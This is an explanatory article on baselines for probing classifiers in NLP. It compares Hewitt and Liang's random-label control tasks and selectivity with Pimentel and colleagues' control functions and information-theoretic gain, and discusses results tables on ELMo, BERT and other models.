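# Control tasks and control functions: random baselines for probing neural representations, and whether they are equivalent

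## What a probe measures and why its score needs a baseline

A neural network that processes language represents each word of a sentence as a vector, a list of often several hundred numbers. People cannot tell what these numbers stand for by looking at them, and probing is one way to find out. A researcher picks a linguistic property, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb, and trains a small separate classifier, called a probe, to predict that property from the vector alone. If the probe predicts well, the researcher counts this as evidence that the network's vectors encode the property.

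It is less clear what counts as a good score. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a critical review of the method, gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8 and points out that this number can't be called high or low without a comparison. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed comparing such a score with the same probe's score on random labels (a control task). *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) proposed altering the vectors instead (a control function). Later that year, *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (Zhu and Rudzicz, 2020) argued that the two methods are equivalent when the randomisation is complete. The dispute involves an older experimental set-up and a few quantities from information theory.

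### How a probing experiment runs

Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, followed a procedure that has changed little since. They trained a translation system, froze its weights, and ran annotated sentences through it to collect one vector per word. They then trained a classifier, the probe, to predict each word's part of speech from its vector, and scored it on held-out sentences. The vector that a network computes for a word at a given layer is the word's representation, R. The label that the probe has to predict is the target, T.

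Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, did the same with image networks and compared their probes to thermometers. A probe has its own parameters, and training them doesn't change the network because no training signal flows back into it.

A word type is an item of the vocabulary, and a token is one occurrence of it in a text. The type "love" occurs as a noun in "love is blind" and as a verb in "they love music". Static word vectors are fixed for each type, so both tokens get the same vector, and no probe can label both correctly from that vector alone. Contextual networks such as ELMo (a recurrent language model) and BERT (a transformer) compute each token's vector from the sentence around it, so the two vectors differ and a probe can give them different labels.

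Choosing these labels is called part-of-speech tagging. Hewitt and Liang used the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated corpus with 45 tags. Their second task was dependency edge prediction. In a dependency analysis, every word except the root attaches to another word, called its head. In "they love music", both "they" and "music" attach to "love". In "love is blind", "love" attaches to "blind" under the scheme Hewitt and Liang used. The probe has to predict the position of a word's head in the sentence, so the number of possible answers grows with the length of the sentence.

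### Two readings of 97 per cent

Hewitt and Liang trained a linear probe on the first layer of ELMo, and it tagged the part of speech of 97.2 per cent of held-out tokens correctly. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3 per cent. Either score looks like proof that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech.

The vectors of nouns may lie in one region and those of verbs in another, so that the probe only had to find the boundary. But the vectors also carry the identity of the word, and most words take the same tag nearly every time they occur. A probe with many parameters and 39,832 training sentences could identify the word from its vector and return the tag that word usually had in training. For an ambiguous word like "love", it would also need some context, such as that the previous word was "they". This would work even if the network had not grouped nouns together, because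 the probe would learn the grouping from its training labels.

*Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post that accompanies the paper, illustrates this with a toy language that has three parts of speech. The network's representation consists of only two symbols, so it cannot distinguish all three, and the probe's errors show this. If the representation also includes word identity, the probe can memorise each word's part of speech. Its errors then disappear, even though the network itself distinguishes the parts of speech no better than before. The post also notes that people can train a classifier on a camera's pictures without concluding that the camera learned to classify images.

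The same concern applies beyond the toy example. As Hewitt and Liang note, if a representation keeps all the information in the sentence, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it.

### The earlier baselines

Researchers knew before 2019 that raw accuracy was hard to interpret, and they had several baselines to compare it with. The simplest is the majority baseline, which ignores the vectors and always predicts the most common label. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* (2019) describes a stricter version, which gives each known word its own most frequent tag and each unknown word the most frequent tag overall. This rule gets one of the two tokens of "love" wrong, but it scores about 90 per cent on English newspaper text, most of the way to 97, without using a network.

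Static word vectors are a second baseline. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) trained their probe on each network's context-free word vectors and on its contextual ones, and attributed the difference in scores to context. For a third baseline, they replaced every ELMo weight above the word layer with random matrices. The resulting network still mixes information between neighbouring words, but does so with untrained weights.

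*What you can cram into a single vector* (Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2018) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. One of its tasks was to predict the tense of a sentence's main verb from a vector for the whole sentence. The majority baseline scored 50.0 per cent, and an average of static word vectors scored 89.1. A recurrent encoder with random weights, running on the same word vectors, scored 89.2, and after training on English–German translation that encoder scored 90.5. The trained encoder was therefore 40.5 points ahead of the majority baseline but only 1.3 ahead of the random encoder. The averaged vectors do well partly because the main verb's tense was also the sentence's majority tense in 95.2 per cent of the test sentences.

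The best-known finding for part-of-speech tagging comes from Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They compared trained LSTMs (a type of recurrent network) with LSTMs whose weights, including word vectors, were still at their random starting values. They also varied the amount of labelled data for the probe. The accuracies below are percentages.

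| | All labelled sentences | 10% of them | 1% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word | 89.9 | 88.6 | 81.8 |
| Untrained LSTM, first layer | 93.7–93.8 | 90.5–90.6 | 74.5 |
| Best trained language model | 97.0 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

With all of the probe's training data, the trained network scored about three points higher than the untrained one. With one per cent of the data, the gap was twenty points, and the untrained network fell below the simple per-word rule. Zhang and Bowman proposed that a probe with plenty of examples memorises configurations of neighbouring words together with their tags, and that random networks preserve the identity of neighbours rather well. To test this, they trained probes to identify a nearby word from a token's vector, and the untrained networks did better than every trained one. This is good evidence that the tagging probes had the information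 they needed for memorisation, but only indirect evidence that they relied on it.

The three-point gap also grows to nearly eight points on a harder task. In the same comparison with full data on a finer set of 1,327 grammatical categories, the best trained network scored 93.1 per cent and the untrained one about 85.4 per cent.

An untrained network's score shows what accuracy was available before training. It does not directly show how much of the answer the probe could supply by itself, and subtracting it from the trained network's score can mislead. Hewitt and Liang found that a probe with one hidden layer tagged 97.0 per cent of tokens correctly from ELMo's second layer and 97.1 per cent from an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors. Subtracting one from the other would suggest that the second layer encodes nothing about parts of speech, a conclusion they rejected with the help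 of their control task.

These LSTM results are dated, but researchers still use the baselines. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, Griffiths and Musolesi (2026) trained small transformers and tested whether they encode who did what to whom. F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 24 to 26 for untrained transformers and 36 to 45 for frozen pre-trained ones. Griffiths and Musolesi call information "decodable" if a probe can extract it, but credit pre-training with it only if there is a gap over the untrained network. In one test, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) requires the probe on hidden states to beat a word-content baseline by at least ten percentage points. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that a probe on a randomly initialised BERT predicts the sentiment of film reviews with non-trivial accuracy,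 and proposes making the comparison with randomised networks a formal hypothesis test.

### The same ambiguity in bits

The argument about controls uses a probe's loss more than its accuracy, and a two-label case is enough to define the terms. Suppose that in some corpus "love" is a noun half the time and a verb the other half. The entropy of the label measures the uncertainty before anyone looks at a vector:

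H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t) = 1 bit.

Now let the representation take two values, a and b, equally often. With a, the token is a noun 90 per cent of the time; with b, it is a verb 90 per cent of the time. The conditional entropy H(T|R) is the average uncertainty that remains once R is known, here 0.469 bits. The mutual information is the reduction:

I(T;R) = H(T) − H(T|R) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits.

These quantities belong to the data and the representation, and no probe has come in yet. A probe outputs its own probabilities q(t|r), which may differ from the true p(t|r). Say that it is too cautious, and gives the likelier label 75 per cent where the truth is 90. Its cross-entropy is the average of −log₂ q(t|r) over the labels that actually occur:

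0.9 × 0.415 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.574 bits.

This exceeds the conditional entropy by 0.105 bits. The excess is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log₂ [p(t|r)/q(t|r)] under the true distribution. It is zero when the probe's probabilities match the true ones and positive otherwise. Since −log₂ q equals −log₂ p plus log₂ (p/q), cross-entropy is always H(T|R) plus the KL term. Substituting H(T) − I(T;R) for H(T|R) gives the identity on which Zhu and Rudzicz build:

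cross-entropy = H(T) − I(T;R) + KL.

In the example, 1 − 0.531 + 0.105 = 0.574. The identity holds in expectation, so the loss on a finite test set varies around 0.574.

The labels fix H(T), so a low loss can come from a representation with much information about the target or from a probe that fits the true distribution closely. Suppose that in a second representation the likelier label is right only 86.4 per cent of the time, and the probe assigns it exactly that probability. This representation has less information about the target than the first, 0.426 bits, but its probe fits better. The KL term is zero, so the loss is again 0.574.

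Real tag sets give larger numbers. Pimentel and colleagues estimated H(T) at 3.61 bits for English with 16 tags. A probe that ignores the vectors and always outputs the overall tag frequencies has the same loss. Their best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.23 bits. Because the KL term is never negative, the difference of 3.38 bits is an estimated lower bound on I(T;R).

One more result limits what can happen to the information term. The data-processing inequality states that no computation on a vector can add information about the label. For any function c,

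I(T; c(R)) ≤ I(T;R).

The same holds from layer to layer in a network, since each layer is a function of the one before. Alain and Bengio give the example of a photograph that may or may not contain a lion. Whether it does is at most one bit of information, and that bit is already in the raw bytes of the file, though no human could find it there quickly.

They also probed an untrained image network for handwritten digits. The error of their linear probes fell from 8 per cent to 2 per cent as the image passed through layers with random weights. Those layers cannot have added information about the digit, but they put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use. In terms of the identity, any fall in cross-entropy along such a chain of layers must come from the KL term. Researchers cannot compute that term and subtract it from the loss, because it depends on the true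 distribution p(t|r), which is unknown.

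## Random labels: control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang wanted to find out how much of a probe's score comes from the probe itself. They assigned a random label to every word type in the vocabulary and trained the same kind of probe, on the same ELMo vectors, to predict those labels. ELMo's training text contains no information about the labels, so a probe that predicts them well must have learned them from its own training data.

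A probe's high score on real part-of-speech tags is weak evidence that the vectors group words by part of speech if the probe can also reproduce almost any arbitrary labelling of the vocabulary. If it does poorly on arbitrary labels but well on real tags, something about the vectors made the real tags easier to learn. Hewitt and Liang therefore want a probe to be selective, meaning that it has high accuracy on the real task and low accuracy on the random one. They prefer to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own skill as well as on the material, rather than to thermometers, as Alain and Bengio do.

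### Building a control task

A control task always belongs to a particular real task and has the same set of possible labels. For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang numbered the 45 tags of the Penn Treebank and drew one number at random for each word type. They gave that number to every token of the type, in the training sentences and the held-out sentences alike. A fresh probe with the same architecture and settings then learned to predict the numbers. Selectivity is the difference between two held-out accuracies:

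selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In their illustration, the five tokens of "The cat ran quickly ." have the control labels 10, 37, 10, 15 and 3, and those of "The dog ran after !" have 10, 15, 10, 42 and 42. "The" and "ran" keep their labels in both sentences. "Cat" and "dog" are both nouns but get different labels, and "dog" shares its label with the adverb "quickly". A word's label doesn't depend on context, so the noun "love" and the verb "love" would have the same control label.

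The random labels follow the frequencies of the real tags in the corpus, so each label is about as common in the control task as in the real one. A probe that ignores the vectors and always guesses the most common label should then score about the same on both tasks, and subtracting the control accuracy removes this advantage. Hewitt and Liang don't consider the exact distribution crucial.

A control task must have two properties, randomness and structure. Randomness means sampling each word type's label independently, so the label of "cat" does not help predict the label of "dog". The network also could not have arranged its vectors to suit the labels, because they did not exist when it was trained. Structure means that a token's label depends only on its word type.

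A random task needs some structure so that a probe can apply what it learned in training to the test set. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues gave every example its own random label and found that neural networks can fit even those labels. Such labels can be used to measure how much a network can memorise from its training set, but on new examples the network can only guess, so held-out accuracy would be at chance whatever the size of the probe. With one label per word type, a probe can use what it has memorised on new sentences, provided it recognises the word from its vector and returns the word's label. Control accuracy therefore depends on the vectors as well as on the probe, and it should rise when word identity is easy to read from the vectors.

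Control accuracy has a ceiling because the probe has to guess the label of any word type that never occurs in the training sentences. The highest score it can expect is the share of held-out tokens whose types do occur in training, plus chance accuracy on the rest. *TnT*, a paper on a statistical part-of-speech tagger, reports that unknown words make up 2.9 per cent of test tokens in the Penn Treebank. With a similar split, the ceiling would be a little over 97 per cent. With real tags, by contrast, what a system learns about known words can help it label unknown ones. The same tagger labelled 85.5 per cent of the unknown words correctly.

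The ceiling drops to chance if the training and test sets share no word types. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), which probes language models for the number of characters in a word, uses such a split and argues that control tasks don't apply to it. The argument seems right for memorised word–label pairs, because these don't help a probe at test time on the real task either. Control accuracy is also at chance for every probe, so it can't be used to distinguish probes that memorise from probes that don't.

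Both situations occur in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), which uses selectivity to measure how well a linear probe can decode 12 properties at 19 training checkpoints of two Pythia language models. For the seven classification tasks, training and test data share word types, so a control probe can score high by memorising. For the other five, which concern the statistics of words and word sequences, training and test data have different word types, so what a control probe memorises doesn't help it on the test set. The formula for selectivity is the same for all 12 properties, but it corrects for what a probe can memorise in the classification tasks only.

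### The version for dependency edges

In dependency edge prediction, the label is a position in the sentence. A fixed random number would not work as a label, because a nine-word sentence, for example, has no position 12. Hewitt and Liang instead gave each word type one of three behaviours with equal probability: attaching to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

Their example is "The Ways and Means Committee will hold a hearing on the bill next Tuesday ." In the real analysis, "hearing" attaches to "hold". In the control task it attaches to the last token, here the full stop, as it would in any other sentence. "Committee" attaches to itself. The first word, "The", and the later "the" have different behaviours, so the capitalised form evidently counts as a separate type. These edges don't form a tree, but the evaluation scores each prediction separately and doesn't require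 one.

The control task for dependency edges has only three behaviours, while the one for tagging has 45 tags. A probe that predicts the same behaviour for every word will be right for about a third of word types. This alone makes it risky to compare selectivity on dependency edges with selectivity on tags.

### How much the probes memorised

For tagging, Hewitt and Liang compared a linear probe with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which have one or two hidden layers between the vector and the output. The dependency probes took a word's vector and the vectors of the whole sentence, and computed a score for each position. The simplest was bilinear, which means it combined the word's vector with the vector at each position through a single weight matrix. Hidden layers had 1,000 units by default. The table gives percentages on held-out sentences, with vectors from ELMo's first layer.

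| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

Adding a hidden layer to the tagging probe raised its accuracy by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random labels. If the ceiling is a little over 97 per cent, the larger probe had memorised nearly everything it could. Hewitt and Liang suggest that its slight advantage on real tags may come from its greater expressivity, and they advise caution in attributing it to ELMo. Linear probes can memorise too, since 71.2 per cent is a high score for labels with no linguistic content.

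On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer did better on the random task than on the real one. The hidden layers also bring a sizeable gain on the real task here, from 89.0 per cent to 92.3 and 93.9. (The paper's running text puts the bilinear probe's selectivity at 16.7, but according to its results table this is the figure with dropout, and the default is 6.6.)

The control task shows how much a probe of this size can memorise when it can succeed only by memorising. On real tags, the same probe may have found a simple boundary between nouns and verbs without memorising much, so the selectivity of 4.5 is not the part of the 97.3 per cent accuracy that is due to ELMo. Low selectivity means we cannot be sure the probe found such a boundary. Hewitt and Liang argue that the more a probe can decide without linguistic information from the vectors, the less its accuracy has to reflect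 that information. Critics have since objected that memorisation should not count against a probe.

To see whether the two kinds of probe solve the real task differently, Hewitt and Liang also trained ten linear probes and ten with one hidden layer, and went through their errors by hand. The larger probes were better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases such as "rental equipment", where the treebank counts "rental" as an adjective. But they often tagged singular proper names ending in -s as plurals, such as "Dataproducts" or the "Operations" in "Cara Operations Co." The linear probes made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang hypothesize that the larger probe picks up signs of plurality and of being a proper name separately, then combines them into a category that does not fit the word. Reading confusion matrices by hand can't confirm this, but if it is right, an expressive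 probe can get some answers wrong because it builds its own distinctions from the features it finds.

### Which limits on the probe helped

Researchers already knew that probes should not be too complex, and many used dropout, which sets a random share of a network's inputs or hidden units to zero during training. Hewitt and Liang compared dropout with four other limits: smaller hidden layers (or, for linear probes, weight matrices of lower rank), fewer training sentences, weight decay (which penalises large weights), and early stopping. They then picked a setting for each probe by hand, aiming for both high accuracy and high selectivity. The last column gives accuracy on the real task under the default settings and under the chosen ones.

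| Task and probe | Selectivity by default | With dropout of 0.4 | With the chosen limit | Real accuracy, default → chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 26.0 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 97.2 → 97.0 |
| Tagging, one hidden layer | 4.5 | 4.1 | 16.6 | 97.3 → 97.2 |
| Tagging, two hidden layers | 4.2 | 3.4 | 15.4 | 97.3 → 97.2 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear | 6.6 | 16.7 | 7.9 | 89.0 → 91.0 |
| Dependency edges, one hidden layer | −0.7 | 0.7 | 6.2 | 92.3 → 90.5 |
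| Dependency edges, two hidden layers | 1.9 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 93.9 → 92.8 |

For part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang limited the hidden layer to ten units, or the linear probe's weight matrix to rank ten. The selectivity of the one-hidden-layer probe rose from 4.5 to 16.6, while its accuracy on real tags fell by 0.1 points. Ten units are apparently enough to distinguish parts of speech, but they leave less room to memorize thousands of unrelated pairs of words and numbers. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the usual probes, with hundreds of hidden units, are much larger than the task requires.

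Training on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of 39,832 also made the tagging probes more selective. The idea was that a probe needs fewer examples to learn a general rule than to memorise a long list. Zhang and Bowman's results with one per cent of the data are consistent with this. For dependency edges, training on fewer sentences reduced accuracy too much, and the right amount of weight decay worked better.

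Dropout did not reliably improve selectivity. It made the linear probe somewhat more selective and the bilinear probe much more so. The bilinear probe was more selective with dropout than with the weight decay that Hewitt and Liang chose for it, although they write that their choices beat dropout in every case. For the probes with hidden layers, which were the ones that needed to become more selective, dropout of 0.4 changed selectivity by less than 1.5 points and lowered it in three of four cases. Early stopping had little effect on tagging but helped the larger dependency probes.

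Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, may do so little because it is meant to narrow the gap between training accuracy and held-out accuracy, and memorising the labels of words doesn't create such a gap. A probe that has memorised the label of "cat" will also get "cat" right in held-out sentences.

Even the effective limits worked only within a narrow range of settings. Hewitt and Liang found that linear and bilinear probes were the most selective overall, and these probes don't require a search for the right settings. But the paper doesn't recommend them for every purpose. Dependency probes with hidden layers were more accurate than the default bilinear probe in nearly every setting reported, which suggests that ELMo encodes some syntactic information in a form that a bilinear function can't read. Someone looking for that information might still prefer an MLP and adjust it for selectivity.

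### Comparing two layers and an untrained network

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang questioned whether this means the first layer represents parts of speech better. They ran the control task on both layers and on a third set of vectors, from an untrained LSTM on top of ELMo's word vectors. The control accuracies below follow from their figures by subtraction.

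| Vectors | Linear probe: real | Control | Selectivity | One hidden layer: real | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained LSTM | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 95.5 | 1.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, layer 1 is 0.6 points ahead of layer 2 in accuracy on real tags but 5.4 points behind in selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to extract from layer 1 because it is closer to the word vectors at the bottom of the network. Word identity is a strong clue to a word's tag, especially in combination with other clues, so the higher accuracy on layer 1 could reflect easier access to word identity rather than a better representation of parts of speech.

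They do not claim to have shown that layer 2 is better. The accompanying blog post, *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, says the result is consistent with their explanation but "merely reopens the question". This caution is justified, because layer 2's advantage in selectivity comes entirely from a control accuracy six points lower. A layer that lost some information about word identity but was otherwise unchanged would gain selectivity in the same way, without representing parts of speech any better.

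Hewitt and Liang draw a firmer conclusion from comparing layer 2 with the untrained network. A probe with one hidden layer is about equally accurate on real tags for both, but on random labels it reaches 95.5 per cent with the untrained network and 88.2 per cent with layer 2. Since the probe on layer 2 has less access to word identity and still predicts real tags about as well, they infer that it must rely on properties that emerged when ELMo was trained.

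The inference is reasonable, though "must" is a little strong. The control measures how well a probe can recognise words when its score depends on doing so, not which clues another probe used for the real tags. With a control accuracy of 88.2 per cent, there is still plenty of word identity to use. Direct evidence would require removing word identity from the vectors and checking whether tagging accuracy drops.

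The pattern is less regular on dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang describe the higher selectivity of layer 2 as consistent across all probes. Selectivity does rise for the probe with one hidden layer, from −1.0 on layer 1 to 1.4 on layer 2, but it falls slightly for the bilinear probe, from 6.7 to 6.2. That half-point drop probably means little, since the paper reports both 89.0 and 89.7 per cent accuracy for a default bilinear probe on layer 1. The untrained network does far worse on this task, with a bilinear accuracy of 79.9 per cent against 84.5 for layer 2, so raw accuracy is enough to show that training helped.

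### Control tasks since 2019

Hewitt and Liang's 2019 results come from a recurrent network, a type of model that transformers have since replaced, but their finding about probe size has held up on newer models. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, for inflection (such as past tense or plural) and lexeme (the dictionary word behind a form, so that "walk" and "walked" count as the same). For the control, they gave each word form a random label. Linear probes were on average more selective than probes with a hidden layer of 64 units on both properties, although the difference for inflection varied a good deal between models and languages.

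Selectivity for inflection was between 40 and 60 points across models and languages, but for lexemes it stayed near zero, even in early layers where the linear probes were right 80 to 100 per cent of the time in English. Li and Subramani read this as a sign that the high lexeme accuracy comes mostly from surface correlations. They also point out that there are far more lexemes than inflectional categories, so task difficulty could explain part of the difference. The similarity between the real task and the control task is a further explanation. A word's form nearly always determines its lexeme, so the real task, like the control, consists largely of recognising a form and returning its label. Low selectivity is therefore to be expected however well a network represents lexemes.

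Other researchers use the control mainly to check a probe they have already chosen. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) does this for BERT and two variants of a small Llama model, and finds significantly lower accuracy on random labels than on real ones in all five tasks. The check addresses Voita and Titov's observation that accuracy can be similar on real and random labels, which led them to measure codelength instead.

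Aduah and Meyer (2025), in *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, applied the method to six typologically diverse African languages that probing studies had mostly left out. They trained probes on every layer of several pre-trained models and designed a control task for MasakhaPOS, a part-of-speech dataset. Models adapted to African languages encoded more information about those languages than massively multilingual models did. Information about the syntax of individual words was concentrated in the middle and last layers, while information about sentence meaning was spread across all layers.

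A comparison like this needs a control, because an adapted model could also score higher if its vectors merely made individual words easier to recognise. Aduah and Meyer conclude from their controls and baselines that the scores reflect information encoded in the models rather than memorisation by the probes. The random labels support this conclusion for part-of-speech tagging.

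## Altered inputs: control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues kept the real labels and altered the vectors, instead of randomising only the labels as Hewitt and Liang had. They agreed that probing needs a controlled baseline, but objected that random labels make an unnatural task and that selectivity penalises memorisation. They based their alternative on a definition of what a probe should measure.

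### Every probe gives a lower bound

People often describe probing as finding out how much information a representation encodes about a property. Pimentel and colleagues take this literally and argue that a probe should estimate I(T;R), the mutual information between the property T and the representation R.

Nobody can compute I(T;R) directly, because the true distribution p(t|r) is unknown, but a trained probe's loss is enough for a bound. As before, the probe's cross-entropy, written H_q(T|R), equals H(T|R) plus a KL term that is never negative. It is therefore at least as large as H(T|R), and subtracting both from H(T) gives

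I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R).

In the earlier example of "love", the vector contained 0.531 bits of information about the label. The probe that assigned the likelier label a probability of 75 per cent had a loss of 0.574 bits, which gives a lower bound of 0.426. A probe that assigned it 85 per cent would have a loss of 0.485 and a bound of 0.515. No probe's bound can exceed 0.531 in expectation, so the highest bound is the closest to the true value.

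Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers should always use the probe with the lowest loss on held-out data, however complex it is. This contradicted the common advice to prefer simple probes, which on this view only loosen the bound. A larger probe helps only if it lowers the held-out loss, because a probe that overfits has a large KL term and gives a loose bound.

The guarantee applies to one representation at a time. The two representations in the earlier example held different amounts of information but had the same loss and therefore the same bound. Anyone who ranks representations by their bounds has to assume that the probes are about equally close to the true distributions.

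### From the vector back to the word

A control function c takes the representation R and returns an altered version, c(R). By the data-processing inequality, c(R) can't contain more information about the label than R does. This holds for any function, so the researcher can choose which information the baseline keeps.

Pimentel and colleagues chose functions that remove the context and leave only the word type. These work in two steps. A function called id recovers the word from its contextual vector, so that BERT's vector for "love" in "love is blind" gives back "love". A look-up function e then returns a vector for that word from a table. They used two main tables:

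- fastText, a set of static word vectors learned from large amounts of text, partly from the character sequences inside words.
- One-hot vectors, which have a 1 in the word's own position and 0 everywhere else. In practice this was a table of random vectors that changed during training along with the rest of the probe.

They also tried random vectors that stayed fixed.

In an experiment nobody has to compute id, because the word is there in the corpus. The function matters for the theory. If it exists, the word type W is a function of the contextual vector, and the data-processing inequality applies at each step:

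I(T;R) ≥ I(T;W) ≥ I(T;e(W)).

A contextual vector therefore contains at least as much information about the label as any static vector for the same word. Pimentel and colleagues call this result intuitive and perhaps trivial.

If the table gives every word a different vector, each vector identifies its word, and the last inequality becomes an equality. The true mutual information is then the same whether the table holds fastText vectors or random numbers, as Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) state in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*. This is a useful check on the experimental results, where the choice of table makes a large difference.

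### What the gain measures

The gain is the difference between the two amounts of information. H(T) cancels, which leaves a difference of conditional entropies:

G = I(T;R) − I(T;c(R)) = H(T|c(R)) − H(T|R).

The chain rule for mutual information shows what this difference means. The information that R and c(R) jointly have about the label is

I(T;R,c(R)) = I(T;c(R)) + I(T;R|c(R)).

Since c(R) is computed from R, it adds no information to R, so the chain rule gives I(T;R) = I(T;c(R)) + I(T;R|c(R)). Subtracting I(T;c(R)) from both sides gives the gain, G = I(T;R|c(R)). This is the information that the vector R provides about the label T beyond what the control vector c(R) provides. If the control keeps the word but drops its context, the gain is the information that context adds.

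Suppose that one token in ten is "love", half the time as a noun and half as a verb, and that every other word has only one possible tag. Knowing the word then leaves an average uncertainty of 0.1 bits per token about the tag. If the contextual vectors reduce the uncertainty for "love" from 1 bit to 0.469, as before, the average falls to 0.047 bits. The gain is only 0.053 bits, although the vectors have resolved more than half of the ambiguity. A small gain can therefore mean that there was little ambiguity for context to resolve.

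### Why the estimate can be negative

The true gain can't be negative, because a conditional mutual information never is. In practice, though, researchers train one probe on R and another on c(R) and subtract the losses. Each loss includes its own KL term, so

estimated gain = G + KL(control probe) − KL(probe on R).

If the probe on R is further from its true distribution than the control probe is from its own, the estimated gain is too low. In the example, with KL terms of 0.08 bits for the probe on R and 0.02 bits for the control probe, the estimate would be −0.007 bits, although the true gain is 0.053 bits.

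Pimentel and colleagues derive a bound on each side:

estimated gain − KL(control probe) ≤ G ≤ estimated gain + KL(probe on R).

These bounds cannot be computed because both KL terms are unknown. They do justify training each probe as well as possible, which can be done separately because the two probes share no parameters. But a better contextual probe raises the estimated gain and a better control probe lowers it, so the estimate can be too high or too low. The estimate of I(T;R) from a single probe, by contrast, can on average only be too low.

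### Gains in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues tested multilingual BERT on eleven languages from the Universal Dependencies treebanks, a collection of corpora annotated in a common format. They used two tasks, part-of-speech tagging and dependency labelling. In dependency labelling, the probe is given a word and its head and has to name the relation between them. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the direct object in "greed can blind love".

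For each estimate, 50 multilayer perceptrons were trained as probes, with the number of layers, hidden size and dropout rate chosen at random. The probe with the lowest validation loss was kept, and its test loss was reported. The table gives the estimated gains as percentages of the label's entropy, H(T).

| Language | Training tokens (part of speech) | Part of speech: gain over fastText | Over one-hot | Dependency label: gain over fastText | Over one-hot |
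|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | −2.0 | 14.0 | 3.1 | 19.0 |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 13.1 |
| English | 203,762 | 4.4 | 11.4 | 12.2 | 19.9 |
| Finnish | 162,584 | −2.0 | 17.1 | 2.2 | 26.0 |
| Indonesian | 97,495 | −0.8 | 8.0 | 8.6 | 18.0 |
| Korean | 295,899 | 8.8 | 27.0 | 8.7 | 26.4 |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 6.5 | 21.6 |
| Tamil | 6,329 | −3.5 | 31.4 | 1.6 | 33.7 |
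| Telugu | 5,082 | −0.1 | 18.6 | 6.2 | 20.9 |
| Turkish | 37,769 | −4.2 | 17.1 | 1.2 | 22.4 |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 2.8 | 6.9 | 8.0 | 11.9 |

For part of speech, BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages. In Turkish, the best probe on BERT had a loss of 0.36 bits, and the best probe on fastText had a loss of 0.23. Because the true gain can't be negative, the BERT probe must have been at least 0.13 bits further from its true distribution than the fastText probe was from its own, sampling error aside. Pimentel and colleagues also explain the result this way, saying that a finite training set makes the functions hard to approximate.

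The difference between the two controls also comes from the probes. In Korean, the measured gain is 0.27 bits over fastText and 0.82 over one-hot vectors. If both tables give each word a distinct vector, the true gain is the same for both, and the extra 0.55 bits reflect only how much harder it was to learn from one-hot vectors. One likely reason is that a probe on one-hot vectors can only guess the tag of a word it never saw in training, while fastText places the word near similar ones.

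The true gain is also at most H(T|W), because context can't remove more uncertainty than the word leaves. Pimentel and colleagues estimated this limit by counting tags in the treebanks, and got 0.14 bits for Korean and 0.09 for Tamil. The estimated gain over one-hot vectors in Tamil is 0.99 bits, eleven times the limit. They warn that counting underestimates H(T|W) in small corpora, where a word that occurs only once looks unambiguous. But the gain over one-hot vectors exceeds the limit in every language except Urdu, and this underestimation seems unlikely to explain all of the excess. With fastText, the gain exceeds the limit only in Korean. The fastText estimates are therefore more believable, and the one-hot estimates probably reflect small training sets more than context.

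On dependency labels, BERT did better than fastText in all eleven languages, though by less than 5 per cent in five of them. The largest gain was 12.2 per cent, in English. Pimentel and colleagues write that BERT encodes at most 12 per cent more information than a simple baseline. These percentages are shares of the total uncertainty, which makes the contribution of context look small. In English, the total was 4.48 bits, of which the fastText probe left 1.00 unexplained and the BERT probe 0.45, so context removed more than half of the uncertainty that fastText left.

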